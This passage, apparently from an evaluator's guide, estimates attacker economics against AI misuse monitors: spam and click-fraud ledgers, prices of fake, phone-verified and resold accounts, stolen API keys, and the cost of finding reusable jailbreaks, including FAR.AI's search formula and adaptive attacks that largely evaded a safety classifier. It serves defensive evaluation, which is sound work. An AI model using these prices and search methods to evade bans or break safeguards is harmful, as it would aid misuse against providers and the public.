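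McCoy and colleagues conclude that such businesses are fragile, but how fragile they are depends on what the defender does. When a filter prevents a sale, the program loses the revenue but avoids paying for the commission, the drugs and the processing. RX-Promotion kept about 29 cents of each dollar of sales after direct costs and needed about 13 cents for indirect costs. If the indirect costs had stayed the same, sales would have had to fall by about 56% before it made a loss. An extra cost equal to 16% of sales would have eliminated the profit even if no orders were lost. Similarly, a monitor that blocks a request may save the attacker the work that would have followed, whereas a ban adds a new expense.

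The ledgers also show what one kind of blocking cost the programs. Mail filters blocked the web addresses that appeared in spam, so the programs kept buying new ones. RX-Promotion spent 1.5% of its sales on web addresses, and GlavMed and SpamIt spent 0.8%. This is the closest thing in the ledgers to the account price a, and it was too low to threaten the business. (The affiliates had costs of their own, such as replacing blocked machines, which the ledgers leave out.)

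In each program, the top 10% of affiliates brought in 75–90% of the revenue. The median affiliate earned $292 a year in commissions at GlavMed, $428 at RX-Promotion and $3,320 at SpamIt, which admitted affiliates by invitation. The top five each made more than $1 million within twelve months.

A model of the average affiliate would therefore fit almost none of them. GlavMed and SpamIt together paid about $62 million in commissions over more than three years, or some $46,000 for each active affiliate, but most affiliates earned far less. If AI misuse is similarly concentrated, the relevant margin is that of the few professionals who produce most of it. Banning them would also reduce misuse disproportionately. McCoy and colleagues calculate that stopping the top three to ten affiliates would have affected 25–40% of a program's revenue.

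### Who pays for a false click

Click fraud needs no customers or product. An advertiser pays an advertising network, such as Google's or Microsoft's, each time someone clicks on its ad. If the ad appeared on another company's website, the network typically keeps 30% of the price and pays 70% to that company, the publisher. Publishers may pass ads on to smaller publishers for a share of the money, and those publishers may do the same. A fraudster can set up a small site at the end of this chain, or sell traffic to someone who has one. The advertiser's money passes through several companies, and none of them can see all the payments.

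In *Characterizing Large-Scale Click Fraud in ZeroAccess*, Pearce, Dave and colleagues (2014) tried to estimate how much money the ZeroAccess botnet took through click fraud. The botnet had infected an estimated 1.9 million computers by August 2013. The researchers had nine days of click records from a leading advertising network and a partial list of infected machines. On the eighth day, December 5, 2013, Microsoft and Europol seized the servers that directed the fraud.

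If a seller's traffic came mainly from ZeroAccess, it should have collapsed within the hour. Legitimate traffic sometimes stops just as suddenly, for example when an advertiser's budget runs out, so the researchers also checked how much of each seller's traffic came from parts of the internet with infected machines. They identified 54 sellers who depended mostly on the botnet. From these they estimated that ZeroAccess produced about a million false clicks a day and cost advertisers about $100,000 a day. They warn that the estimate is coarse because they extrapolated from one network's records to the rest.

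At those figures, advertisers lost about ten cents per click. Publishers would have received at most seven cents of this, and the botnet's operators would have received an unknown part of that. An evaluator who used the advertisers' loss as the attacker's revenue would overstate that revenue by at least 40%.

A botnet operator also has to acquire the machines. *ViceROI* (Dave, Guha and Zhang, 2013) cites a 2011 price of 18 cents per infected computer. The publishers' share of the revenue from ZeroAccess's clicks, spread over 1.9 million machines, comes to a little under four cents per machine per day. Even if the operators had received all of it, they would have needed about five days to recover the price of a machine. A defender who cleaned up infected computers within a day or two would have made them lose money, though the clicks would have continued until the cleanup.

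### Catching fraud by its earnings

Dave and colleagues use the fraudster's need for profit to detect him. A dishonest publisher risks losing his account and perhaps going to prison, so they argue that he would be better off running an honest site if it earned him as much. Fraud should therefore show up as unusually high earnings, whatever method produces the clicks.

The advertising network can check this because it pays the publishers. ViceROI, the filter that Dave and colleagues built, adds up the revenue from each user's clicks on a publisher's site and takes the logarithm. It then sorts these values and keeps N evenly spaced points from the distribution, where N is 100. The average of the same points for a group of trusted publishers serves as a baseline. If vᵢ is the publisher's value at point i and bᵢ is the baseline, the publisher's score is

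S = Σ |vᵢ − bᵢ|

The filter flags the publisher if S is greater than Nτ. The network sets the threshold τ based on how many false alarms it will accept. After flagging a publisher, the filter cancels the charge only for clicks from users in the abnormal part of the distribution.

Dave and colleagues tested the ViceROI filter on three weeks of records from a large advertising network, covering thousands of publishers and millions of users. With false alarms limited to 0.5%, it caught 23.6% of the click fraud, and 88.3% of what it flagged was fraud. Only one of the network's nearly one hundred existing filters did better, and it looked for a single known attack. ViceROI found six different kinds of fraud without being tuned for them, including botnets and browser add-ons that insert ads into other companies' pages. A professor quoted by UC San Diego said that a major network had adopted the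 approach with "immediate major impact", although the university was praising its own researcher's work.

The filter's catch rate of 23.6% understates its effect, because the filter also limits what uncaught fraud can earn. A botnet operator who wants to avoid it has to take less money from each machine. In a simulation, he needed about 100 times as many machines to earn the same revenue without being flagged. Dave and colleagues say this could cut his profit by up to 99%, but it could also put him out of business. If each machine costs 18 cents and used to bring in less than $18, he would now lose money on every one.

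The argument assumes that the fraudster has an honest alternative. Someone who can't attract real visitors may be content to earn less from fraud than an honest publisher earns. The filter also stopped flagging a simulated publisher once about half of its users were genuine.

Providers of AI models have a harder task because they see what an attacker spends with them but not what he earns. They can still use the fact that each account has to earn back its price. The attacker with a two-cent margin per request and $2 accounts needs 100 uncaught requests from each account to break even. If few honest customers send 100 similar requests, his accounts will stand out even when each request looks harmless. If he spreads his requests over more accounts so that each sends fewer than 100, he will lose money.

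A monitor of this kind would require information about how trusted customers normally use their accounts, but not about what the attacker was doing. It would work best against bulk abuse with thin margins. It might flag accounts like Moonshot's, which had more than 3,000 exchanges each, although some honest software developers use a model just as heavily. It would be useless against an attacker with a $5 margin per request, since a single request more than pays for his $2 account.

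### How the figures mislead

Much of what outsiders know about underground markets comes from advertisements. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), Herley and Florêncio ask why anyone would sell a stolen login for a tiny fraction of the money in the account. They argue that either the money is hard to get out or the seller is a cheat. Buyers who can't tell good merchandise from bad will pay little for any of it, so sellers with something valuable prefer to deal with partners they trust. Economists call this a lemon market. An advertised price in such a market isn't evidence that anybody paid it, and multiplying it by the number of advertisements can greatly overstate the market's size.

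Experts' guesses can be even further off. Before the Storm experiment, newspapers widely quoted an IBM researcher as saying that the botnet's spam made "millions and millions of dollars every day". Kanich and colleagues' estimate of its pharmacy sales was hundreds of times lower.

Surveys of victims have a different weakness, because a few large answers can determine the result and nobody can report a negative loss to offset an exaggerated one. If one of 2,000 respondents reports losing $100,000 to fraud, that answer alone adds $50 to the average loss. Scaled up to a country of 250 million adults, it adds $12.5 billion to the national total, even if the person misremembered.

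A survey of attackers would more likely err in the other direction, by underestimating income. If incomes are as uneven as those in the pharmacy ledgers, a small sample would probably miss the few people who earn most of the money. If it did include one of them, it would make attackers in general seem to earn far more than they do.

Ledgers avoid these problems but cover only businesses that lasted long enough for their ledgers to be worth stealing. GlavMed, SpamIt and RX-Promotion had each operated for about five years or more. *Folex* (2013) examines a smaller leaked ledger, which records just over $6 million in sales in more than two years at a program for herbal remedies and counterfeit luxury goods. Programs that failed within months are missing, so a profit of 16% reflects successful programs rather than what a newcomer should expect. This bias matters less to an evaluator than to an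 economist, because the surviving attackers are the ones a monitor has to deal with for longest.

The pharmacy ledgers also made it possible to check an earlier method of estimating sales from outside. Researchers had placed pairs of orders and used the rise in order numbers to estimate how many other people had bought something in between. The true number of completed orders was 8–35% lower, because some customers abandoned their orders and some payments failed. But the researchers had also assumed an average order of $100, when the real average was $115 to $135. These errors partly canceled out, leaving the revenue estimates within 13% of the truth. An evaluator can't assume that errors will cancel out in other estimates. The same method had put seven leading pharmacy programs at about 86,000 orders a month, while another team, using a different method, had estimated more than 640,000.

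### From a spam study to a margin

To estimate the margin per request from the Storm experiment, an evaluator first needs to decide what one request to an AI model is worth to the spammer. Suppose the spammer asks a model for a new advertising text and sends it to a million addresses. The margin is then the income from those messages, minus the cost of sending them and the price of the request.

The experiment recorded only 28 attempted purchases, and a campaign with the same underlying rate could easily have produced anywhere from 19 to 40 by chance. The ledgers help estimate the commission and the share of orders that customers paid for. They also show that returning customers provided 38% of SpamIt's revenue. If the experiment missed all of those later orders and the spammer earned commission on them, his income would be about 1.6 times as high.

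| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted purchases per 347.6 million messages | 19 | 28 | 40 |
| Average order | $98 | $98 | $98 |
| Share of orders paid for | 65% | 80% | 92% |
| Spammer's commission | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Multiplier for repeat orders | 1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Income per million messages | $1.00 | $3.30 | $8.30 |

The middle values for payment and repeat orders are estimates based on judgment. The low and high columns assume every uncertainty shifts the result in the same direction, so the true value is more likely to lie between them, if the experiment was typical. Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying their conversion rates to other campaigns.

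The cost of sending makes a bigger difference than anything in the table. Kanich and colleagues cite a price of nearly $80 per million messages, and Dave and colleagues cite $20 a few years later. A spammer who paid either price would lose money even in the high case. A spammer who owns a botnet pays close to nothing for another million messages, and if the request costs a cent, his margin is roughly $1 to $8. The break-even detection rate is then between 33% and 81% with $2 accounts, and between 5% and 29% with $20 accounts. The evaluator still can't say exactly what detection rate the monitor needs, but catching 30% of requests would probably be enough with $20 accounts and not with $2 accounts.

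If the spammer instead asks the model for a separate message to each person, each request brings in only a few millionths of a dollar. If a request costs a tenth of a cent, the messages would have to bring in 120 to 1,000 times as much as Storm's to cover that cost. That may be possible for a scam that takes thousands of dollars from each victim, but not for ordinary pharmacy spam.

Even the $1 to $8 is an upper limit on the model's value to the spammer, because Storm's operators made their money without AI. If the spammer could write a text himself in ten minutes or reuse an old one, the model is worth only the time it saves or the extra sales it brings. An evaluator should subtract what the attacker could earn without the model before calculating q*.

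The sales rate is the first of these inputs to replace, because mail filters, shoppers and the messages themselves have changed since 2008. Hughes and colleagues found scammers using AI to write their opening messages, which lowers labor costs and may raise the response rate. The prices for infected machines and for sending spam are also too old to use. The commission rates and the concentration of earnings seem more likely to still hold, because advertisers still want payment for the risks they take and a few people are still much better at the work than the rest. Those figures are reasonable starting points, though they may no longer be correct.

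The ledgers offer a last way to check the calculation. McCoy and colleagues identified the affiliate who operated Storm and found that he had received only $169,000 for directly advertising SpamIt's shops in almost three years of records. Kanich and colleagues had estimated from their experiment that a year of continuous sending would earn about $1.75 million in commissions. Storm didn't send pharmacy spam every day, and its operator may also have worked for other programs or rented the botnet to affiliates who collected the commissions themselves. But if the $169,000 was most of what the spam earned, even the figures in the table's low column may be too high.

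## Pricing fake accounts and access to AI models

A spammer with a margin of $1 per request, the low end of the estimate from Storm, breaks even at a detection rate of 33% if a replacement account costs $2, and at 96% if it costs $0.04.

An error in the account price matters most when the price is close to the margin. With the same $1 margin, doubling the price from 50 cents to $1 lowers the break-even rate from 67% to 50%. Doubling it from four cents to eight lowers the rate by less than four percentage points, and doubling it from $20 to $40 lowers it by about two. An evaluator can therefore start with a rough price estimate and refine it only if it is near the margin.

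### Puzzles, email addresses and Twitter accounts

Attackers can buy accounts from merchants who register them in bulk. The price has to cover what the merchant spends to pass the sign-up checks. One common check is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as reading distorted letters. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied services that pay people to solve these puzzles for customers.

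Researchers bought CAPTCHA solutions from eight services over about five months, normally sending each service one CAPTCHA every five minutes. Prices ranged from $1 to $20 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs. At seven of the eight services, 86–89% of the answers were correct, and the $20 service made slightly more errors than one that charged $2. The lowest price for adequate work is therefore a better estimate of what an attacker pays than the average advertised price.

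Wages for solving CAPTCHAs fell from as much as $10 per 1,000 in 2007 to about 75 cents in 2010, as employers moved the work to countries with cheaper labor. The security company F5 later tried the job and earned about 40 cents per 1,000, according to its article *How Cybercriminals Bypass CAPTCHA*.

At $1 per 1,000, a puzzle adds a tenth of a cent to the price of an account. Motoyama and colleagues still thought it useful. They took the Storm experiment's figure of about $0.00001 in sales per message and calculated that a new email account would pay for its puzzle after about 100 messages. An email provider could leave the puzzle to deter the least efficient spammers and use more expensive defenses only on accounts that approach that number. (A spammer who keeps half of the sales as commission would need about 200 messages.)

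The most thorough study of prices for whole accounts is *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), by Thomas, McCoy and colleagues. With Twitter's permission, they bought 121,027 accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, usually 1,000 at a time. The median price was four cents per account. Merchants filled 70% of the orders within a day, and each merchant's prices stayed roughly stable.

Accounts with a confirmed email address cost an average of $47 per 1,000, compared with $30 for those without. Email addresses sold for about $6 per 1,000 on one forum, so requiring confirmation seems to have raised the price by more than the cost of the address, probably because answering the confirmation message took extra work. Adding up the prices of an account's ingredients can therefore underestimate its price.

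The advertised price also excludes the cost of bad accounts. Eight merchants tried to sell the researchers a total of 3,317 duplicates, and one offered the same 1,000 accounts three times. After delivery, either the merchant or another customer logged in to 10% of the accounts.

Toward the end of the study, Twitter disabled an estimated 95% of the accounts that these merchants had registered. The researchers immediately ordered 14,067 more, and 90% of them were disabled by the time they arrived. Merchants had hardly changed their prices, but a buyer who paid four cents and got no replacements would have spent 40 cents per working account, ten times the list price. Two weeks later, 54% of new purchases arrived disabled, which brings the figure down to about nine cents. The merchants' advertisements alone would not have shown this rise and fall in the cost of a working account.

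### The price of a phone number

A phone check costs attackers more than a puzzle or an email confirmation. Thomas and colleagues found Facebook accounts advertised for $0.45 to $1.50 with a verified phone number and about $0.10 without one. They had permission to buy only Twitter accounts, so they couldn't test whether these offers were genuine.

Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues then made test purchases of phone-verified Google accounts. They bought the first 2,217 from seven merchants at $85 to $500 per 1,000. All worked on delivery, but Google had disabled 68% within a month. The more expensive accounts were generally better. An evaluator should therefore use the price and detection rate for the same kind of account. Combining the price of the cheapest accounts with the detection rate for the most durable ones would make an attack look more profitable than it is.

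The full study, *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), covers ten months and 4,695 purchases. The market price fell by 30–40% during that time, which the study links mainly to a supply of free internet phone numbers. The price returned to its earlier level after Google restricted the phone companies whose numbers were most often involved in abuse. A provider that tracks these prices can use a sudden fall as a warning that one of its checks has stopped working.

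More recent prices come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced in the journal *Science*. The index tracks what sellers charge each day to receive a verification text message for a fake account, in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge gives these averages for the year to July 2025:

| Country of the phone number | Average price per verification |
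|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

An attacker will use phone numbers from the cheapest country that the provider accepts. If a provider rejects Russian numbers but accepts British ones, passing its phone check costs the attacker about ten cents, regardless of the price of Japanese numbers.

Prices also differ by platform. According to bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?*, verifying an account by text message costs an average of $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram, where other people can see the number. It costs $0.08 to $0.12 for Facebook, X, Instagram, TikTok, LinkedIn and Amazon. Each price covers only the text message, so an account that needs a phone number costs at least that much.

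### Networks that resell AI models

Someone who wants to misuse an AI model can pay a reseller network for each request instead of buying accounts, and the network replaces any accounts that the provider bans. In February 2026, Anthropic described a network of more than 20,000 accounts. Replacing all of them at $2 each would have cost over $40,000. These networks spread their traffic across Anthropic's own service and other companies' cloud platforms, so a ban in one place did not cut off their customers.

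Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes further distillation campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. It says that resellers open accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, and also use keys stolen from legitimate customers. For three of the laboratories, Anthropic gives enough detail to estimate how far an account's price was spread:

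| Laboratory | Accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account | Cost per exchange if an account costs $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, 10 days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 56 | 3.6 cents |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | more than 1,500 | more than 400,000 | about 270 | 0.7 cents |
| Zhipu, 10 days | 273 | 770,609 | about 2,800 | 0.07 cents |

The figures in the last column are probably too high, because some accounts may have made other requests before or after the period that Anthropic counted. The Zhipu figure also depends on the assumption that the 273 accounts made all of the exchanges. Even so, the same $2 account could cost one operation about 50 times as much per exchange as it costs another. An evaluator can't tell from the price of an account alone how much of a burden that price is to the attacker.

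Alibaba ran the largest campaign, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In a separate case, Anthropic traced a single account to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Customers who share an account split its price, but one customer's misuse can get it closed for everyone.

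A ban does little more than briefly delay someone who buys access from a reseller by the request. The reseller pays for the replacement accounts, so an evaluator should apply the profit equation to the reseller.

The reseller may have a second source of income. Anthropic found that some networks save their customers' conversations with Claude, often without telling them, and sell them to laboratories as training data. SenseTime bought such conversations. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect them. If a reseller earns two cents on a request and can sell the saved exchange for another cent, his break-even detection rate with $2 accounts rises from 1% to 1.5%. He could also use the extra income to lower his prices.

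All of these are Anthropic's own findings about its competitors. The company also supports limits on chip exports to China and argues that the campaigns undermine them, so it has a political interest in the findings as well as a commercial one. It attributed the February campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of this, and neither of Anthropic's statements about the campaigns quotes a reply from the laboratories it names. For estimating prices, though, the number of accounts matters more than who was behind them, and Anthropic is well placed to count the accounts it banned, although that count leaves out any it failed to notice.

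### Paying for one model and getting another

Independent researchers have also found a large resale market, though their work doesn't test Anthropic's claims about particular laboratories. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched the code published with scientific papers for "shadow APIs", services that sell access to well-known models in places where the developers don't, without disclosing where they send the requests. They found 17 such services, used in 187 papers altogether. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services.

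The researchers tested three popular resellers in detail. They sent specially chosen questions to 24 endpoints (addresses where programs can reach a particular model) and compared the answers with the known response patterns of different models. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed this identity check, and another three gave answers that differed substantially from the official model's. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% on a set of medical exam questions through the official service but only about 37% through the three resellers.

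This kind of identity check can't prove which model gave an answer, and Zhang and colleagues don't extend their results to the 14 services they didn't test. They also found that four of the 17 services had closed, so customers who had paid in advance could have lost their unspent money.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later compared 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with the official services. Answers differed from the official ones at seven of the ten resellers that undercut the official price, and at two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few resellers, the gap between the two groups could be chance. In a repeat test 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of reseller and model had gone from passing to failing or the reverse, so a buyer can't test a reseller once and rely on the result. The researchers chose resellers with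 English websites that took cards or PayPal. Resellers that serve criminals may be worse.

If every endpoint that failed the identity check were worthless to the buyer, he would have to pay for 24 to get 13 good ones, which would raise the true price by about 85%. If he also had to reject the three with substantial differences, the true price would be 2.4 times the advertised one. Both figures are too high for someone who wants a simple scam message, because a weaker model can write one well enough. They may be too low for someone who needs a leading model for difficult work, since he also has to spend time and money checking what he has bought.

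Resellers can also overcharge. For identical requests, five of the services that Wu and colleagues tested reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. At one of the six services where the researchers could compare charges with the account balance, the customer paid for the extra tokens. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, 60,000 extra tokens would add 30 cents to a request, which is 15 times a two-cent margin.

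Substitution and overcharging reduce the margin m for a customer who pays per request, while accounts that don't work raise the account price a for someone who buys whole accounts. An evaluator should count each loss only once.

### Stolen keys and criminal subscriptions

An API key is a code that lets a program use a customer's paid account. If someone steals the key, the customer pays for the thief's requests. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on research by the security vendor Bitsight, which followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. One seller on these forums offered an automated hacking tool that runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys. Bitsight expects a trade in stolen keys to develop around such tools.

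A stolen key changes both terms of the profit equation. Suppose a request costs $1 and brings in $1.02. An attacker who pays for the request has a margin of two cents, and if his account cost $2, he breaks even when the monitor catches 1% of his requests. With a stolen key, somebody else pays for the request and his margin is $1.02. Even if a replacement key also costs him $2, the break-even rate rises to 34%.

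The going rate for stolen keys is less clear than the rates for other goods, but an evaluator can set an upper limit. Buyers have no reason to pay more than the official price of the usage they expect to get before the owner or the provider cancels the key. In one case Anthropic investigated, an attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks. Since buyers can't know how long a key will last, most would presumably pay only a small part of that price.

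Prices for other kinds of access are easier to find:

| What is for sale | Advertised price in 2026 | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal AI subscription | $20–50 a month | Positive Technologies, a security vendor |
| Open and commercial models from the reseller CloseRouter | about $0.10 per million tokens | Bitsight, a security vendor |
| Input to the Chinese model GLM from a reseller | $0.053 per million tokens (official price: $1.12) | Bitsight |

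The Russian news site CNews published the subscription prices in December and also reported that sellers pass off ordinary language models as special hacking tools. The GLM price is about 95% below the official one, but that doesn't prove theft, because anyone can download GLM and run it on rented computers.

Security vendors sell protection against the crimes they describe, so they have some reason to make those crimes look cheap and common. Their figures are also asking prices, and Herley and Florêncio warned against treating asking prices as evidence of actual sales. The figures are most useful for checking whether an estimate is plausible.

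### Choosing low, middle and high values

The account price should include everything an attacker loses when the provider closes an account. An evaluator can divide the price of a replacement by the share of replacements that work, and should then add any prepaid credit the attacker can't recover and the value of the time it takes to set up the new account. If sellers replace dead accounts for free, as some of the Twitter merchants did for 48 hours, the evaluator should use the replacement price without dividing it.

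The table below applies this to a provider that requires a phone number. In the low case, an attacker registers his own accounts, paying 26 cents to verify an American phone number and a few cents for an email address, solving a puzzle and other small costs. The other two cases use prices from one shop that offered phone-verified accounts on 11 platforms for $2.10 to $40 each, according to *SecuritySnack*, by the security vendor DomainTools. None of the platforms was an AI service, so these prices are stand-ins for the price of an AI account. The share of accounts that work and the lost credit are assumptions, and the table leaves out the attacker's time.

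| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a replacement | $0.30 | $2.10 | $40 |
| Share that work | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Prepaid credit lost | $0 | $2 | $20 |
| **Account price (a)** | **$0.30** | **$6.20** | **$100** |
| Break-even detection rate, margin of $0.02 | 6% | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| Break-even detection rate, margin of $1 | 77% | 14% | 1% |
| Break-even detection rate, margin of $5 | 94% | 45% | 5% |

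A monitor that catches 20% of requests would make the two-cent attacker unprofitable in every column. Against an attacker with a $1 margin, it would be strong enough at the middle price but far too weak at the low one. When the conclusion changes between columns, the evaluator should use the low value unless there is evidence that attackers can't get accounts at that price, because they will look for the cheapest accounts that serve their purpose. The high value suits a provider that checks every customer's identity, if test purchases confirm that such accounts are expensive.

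Test purchases are affordable. Thomas and colleagues spent a little over $5,000 on Twitter accounts in ten months, according to Krebs on Security (2013). With the provider's permission, an evaluator could buy a small batch from several merchants every two weeks and record the price, the delivery time, how many accounts work on arrival and how many still work a month later. The evaluator should also send some of the accounts the kind of test traffic used to measure the detection rate, because an account that survives unused may not last long once it sends abusive requests. Thomas and colleagues found that Twitter had caught only 8% of the accounts they bought and left idle.

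## Setting the red team's budget and measuring the cost of an attack

A red team can measure F, the cost of finding a bypass, by looking for one and recording what it spends. The result depends on how long the team keeps looking. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reports that testers eventually found a bypass, usually called a "jailbreak", for every leading model the institute tested. An evaluator therefore learns little from the fact that a bypass exists. The evaluator needs to know whether a particular attacker could afford to find it, and can base the red team's budget on what that attacker could spend.

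### From expected revenue to a budget

The evaluator starts by choosing an attacker, such as the fraudster from the earlier example who makes $180 a day against a monitor with a 20% detection rate. A bypass that works for 30 days is worth $5,400 to him, and he has no reason to pay more than that for it. In the notation of the profit equation, the most he would spend is

F_max = Tk[m(1 − q)/q − a]

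The limit varies a great deal from one attacker to another, as these invented cases show. All three pay $2 per account:

| Attacker | Detection rate | Accounts per day | Limit if the bypass lasts 10 days | Limit if it lasts 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes $0.02 per request | 0.5% | 10 | $198 | $594 |
| Makes $5 per request | 20% | 10 | $1,800 | $5,400 |
| Makes $5 per request | 20% | 100 | $18,000 | $54,000 |

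The evaluator should also subtract what the attacker could earn another way. If the fraudster in the second row could make $100 a day from another scheme, the bypass improves his income by only $80 a day, and his limit for 30 days falls to $2,400.

The detection rate in this calculation applies while the bypass is in use, so the evaluator can't measure it until the red team has found a bypass. The evaluator has to start with a guess and recalculate the limit afterward.

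The red team then gets the same money, time and skill as the attacker. Five specialists with $5,400 to spend on requests are much stronger than a lone fraudster with the same budget, so their hours should come out of the budget at the rate the attacker would have to pay for similar skill. At $100 an hour, 54 hours of work would use up all of it. The provider should also treat the team's accounts like anyone else's, so that the team loses accounts and has to replace them.

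Before the search begins, the evaluator decides what counts as a reusable bypass. One reasonable standard is that it works on three-quarters of a set of requests the red team hasn't seen. The team stops at the first bypass that meets the standard and reports how much money, how many hours and accounts, and how many days it took.

If the team spends the whole $5,400 and finds nothing, it hasn't shown that a bypass costs more than $5,400. If each dollar has the same small chance of success and the average cost is exactly $5,400, the team still has a 37% chance of finding nothing. To be 95% confident that the average cost is above the attacker's limit, the team has to spend about three times that limit, or $16,200, without success.

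One early success is just as hard to interpret. If a team finds a bypass after spending $1,000, the average cost could plausibly be anywhere from about $270 to $39,500. Five separate searches that averaged $1,000 would narrow the range to roughly $490 to $3,100. An evaluator will therefore learn more about the average cost from several small searches than from one big one.

### FAR.AI's dollar metric

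The nonprofit FAR.AI estimated such costs in July 2026 for the flagship models of four companies. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* covers five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. It counts a bypass as universal, meaning reusable, if it works on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one domain. A program drew 1,000 candidate attacks at random from FAR.AI's toolkit and tried each on eight requests per domain. Candidates that did well were tried on 24 more requests, and those that did well again were tried on the full set. An experienced red-teamer also assembled 500 candidates by hand.

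| Model | Reusable bypasses among 1,000 random candidates | Average cost of each | Reusable bypasses among the expert's 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | none found | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | none found | 0 |

The averages are FAR.AI's total spending divided by the number of bypasses it found, which implies that it spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. An attacker needs only one bypass and would stop there. FAR.AI therefore also uses a formula for the expected cost of the first one. In simplified notation, it is

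cost = c × [K₁ + s(K₂ − K₁)] × N/W × R

Here c is the average price of a request. The attacker screens each candidate on K₁ requests, then runs a full test of K₂ requests on the share s that pass. FAR.AI sets K₁ at 8 and K₂ at 103. N is the number of candidates, and W is the sum of their chances of passing both tests, so N/W is the average number the attacker has to try before one succeeds. R corrects for near-duplicates. If ten successful candidates are all variations on one idea, the attacker has one thing to find instead of ten, so R goes up.

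Suppose a request costs two cents and a tenth of the candidates pass the screen. The attacker then makes an average of 17.5 requests per candidate, which costs 35 cents. If one candidate in 200 works, he spends an average of $70 to find one that works, or $140 if near-duplicates double the search.

The formula gives a cost of $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini in four of the five domains. Without the quick screen, costs would have been about five to eleven times as high. The search found no reusable bypass for either model in biology, so FAR.AI gives only a lower bound of $14,200 there. It gives the same bound for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in all five domains. Since the bound is identical wherever the search failed, it reflects the size of the search and can't show which of these models is harder to break.

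The two calculations can give very different costs for the same domain. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyberattacks as Grok's weakest domain, with a bypass costing $24. The formula gives $206 for that domain, the highest of Grok's four estimates. Grok's median cost also ranged from $120 to $323 depending on the settings of the quick screen. At every setting, Grok was the cheapest to break and Gemini the next cheapest, so the ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the dollar amounts.

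### What FAR.AI's figures leave out

FAR.AI used only fixed attacks, which don't change in response to what the model does. Adaptive attacks were too expensive to run on such a large scale, but an attacker who needs only one bypass may be able to afford them, and they tend to do better against strong safeguards. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an adaptive attack on three Claude models older than Fable 5, and the safety classifier failed to block 92–100% of the exchanges. The $14,200 bound therefore doesn't apply to an attacker who can run an adaptive attack.

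The dollar figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. FAR.AI says that for anyone else, the figures indicate relative difficulty rather than actual cost.

The automatic grader biases the estimates in the other direction. When FAR.AI's staff labeled 600 responses by hand, they found that the grader had missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If the misses are spread evenly, a bypass that works on 95% of requests will score about 73%, below the 75% standard. In biology the grader missed a third of the successes, so even a perfect bypass would score only 67% on average. This may be part of the reason FAR.AI found no bypass that met the standard in biology on Grok 4.5 or Gemini. But the misses can't have been spread quite that evenly, because ten of the expert's candidates met the standard in biology on the older Grok 4.3.

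These figures are all for models that were current in July. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has November results for newer models, but it reports success rates rather than costs. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 71 and 18 attempts, respectively, to succeed once. That success might not be reusable, so these numbers can't replace FAR.AI's. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on December 1, introduces another index for comparing how well models' refusals hold up under attack, but it doesn't estimate the cost of breaking them either. An evaluator who needs a dollar figure for a current model will probably have to run the search again.

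### Measuring effort in computation

When an attacker has to work on each request separately, the cost per success is a more useful measure than the cost of a reusable bypass. *TRACE* (2026) calculates it by dividing the average spending per request by the success rate. If an attacker spends ten cents on each request and 2% of them succeed, each success costs $5 on average. Dividing this by the cost per success on an undefended model gives the factor by which the defense raises the attacker's cost.

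An average of this kind doesn't show how the chance of success grows as the attacker spends more. Ehghaghi and colleagues plot this growth as a risk-compute curve. They let an attack make up to λ tries at each harmful request, with λ rising to ten, and record two numbers at each limit:

- R(λ), the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded
- C(λ), the average amount of computation spent per request so far

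Each run of a model takes an estimated 2NL arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and L is the number of tokens the model processes. The total for an attack includes the computation used by any second model that helps with it and by the model that judges whether it succeeded.

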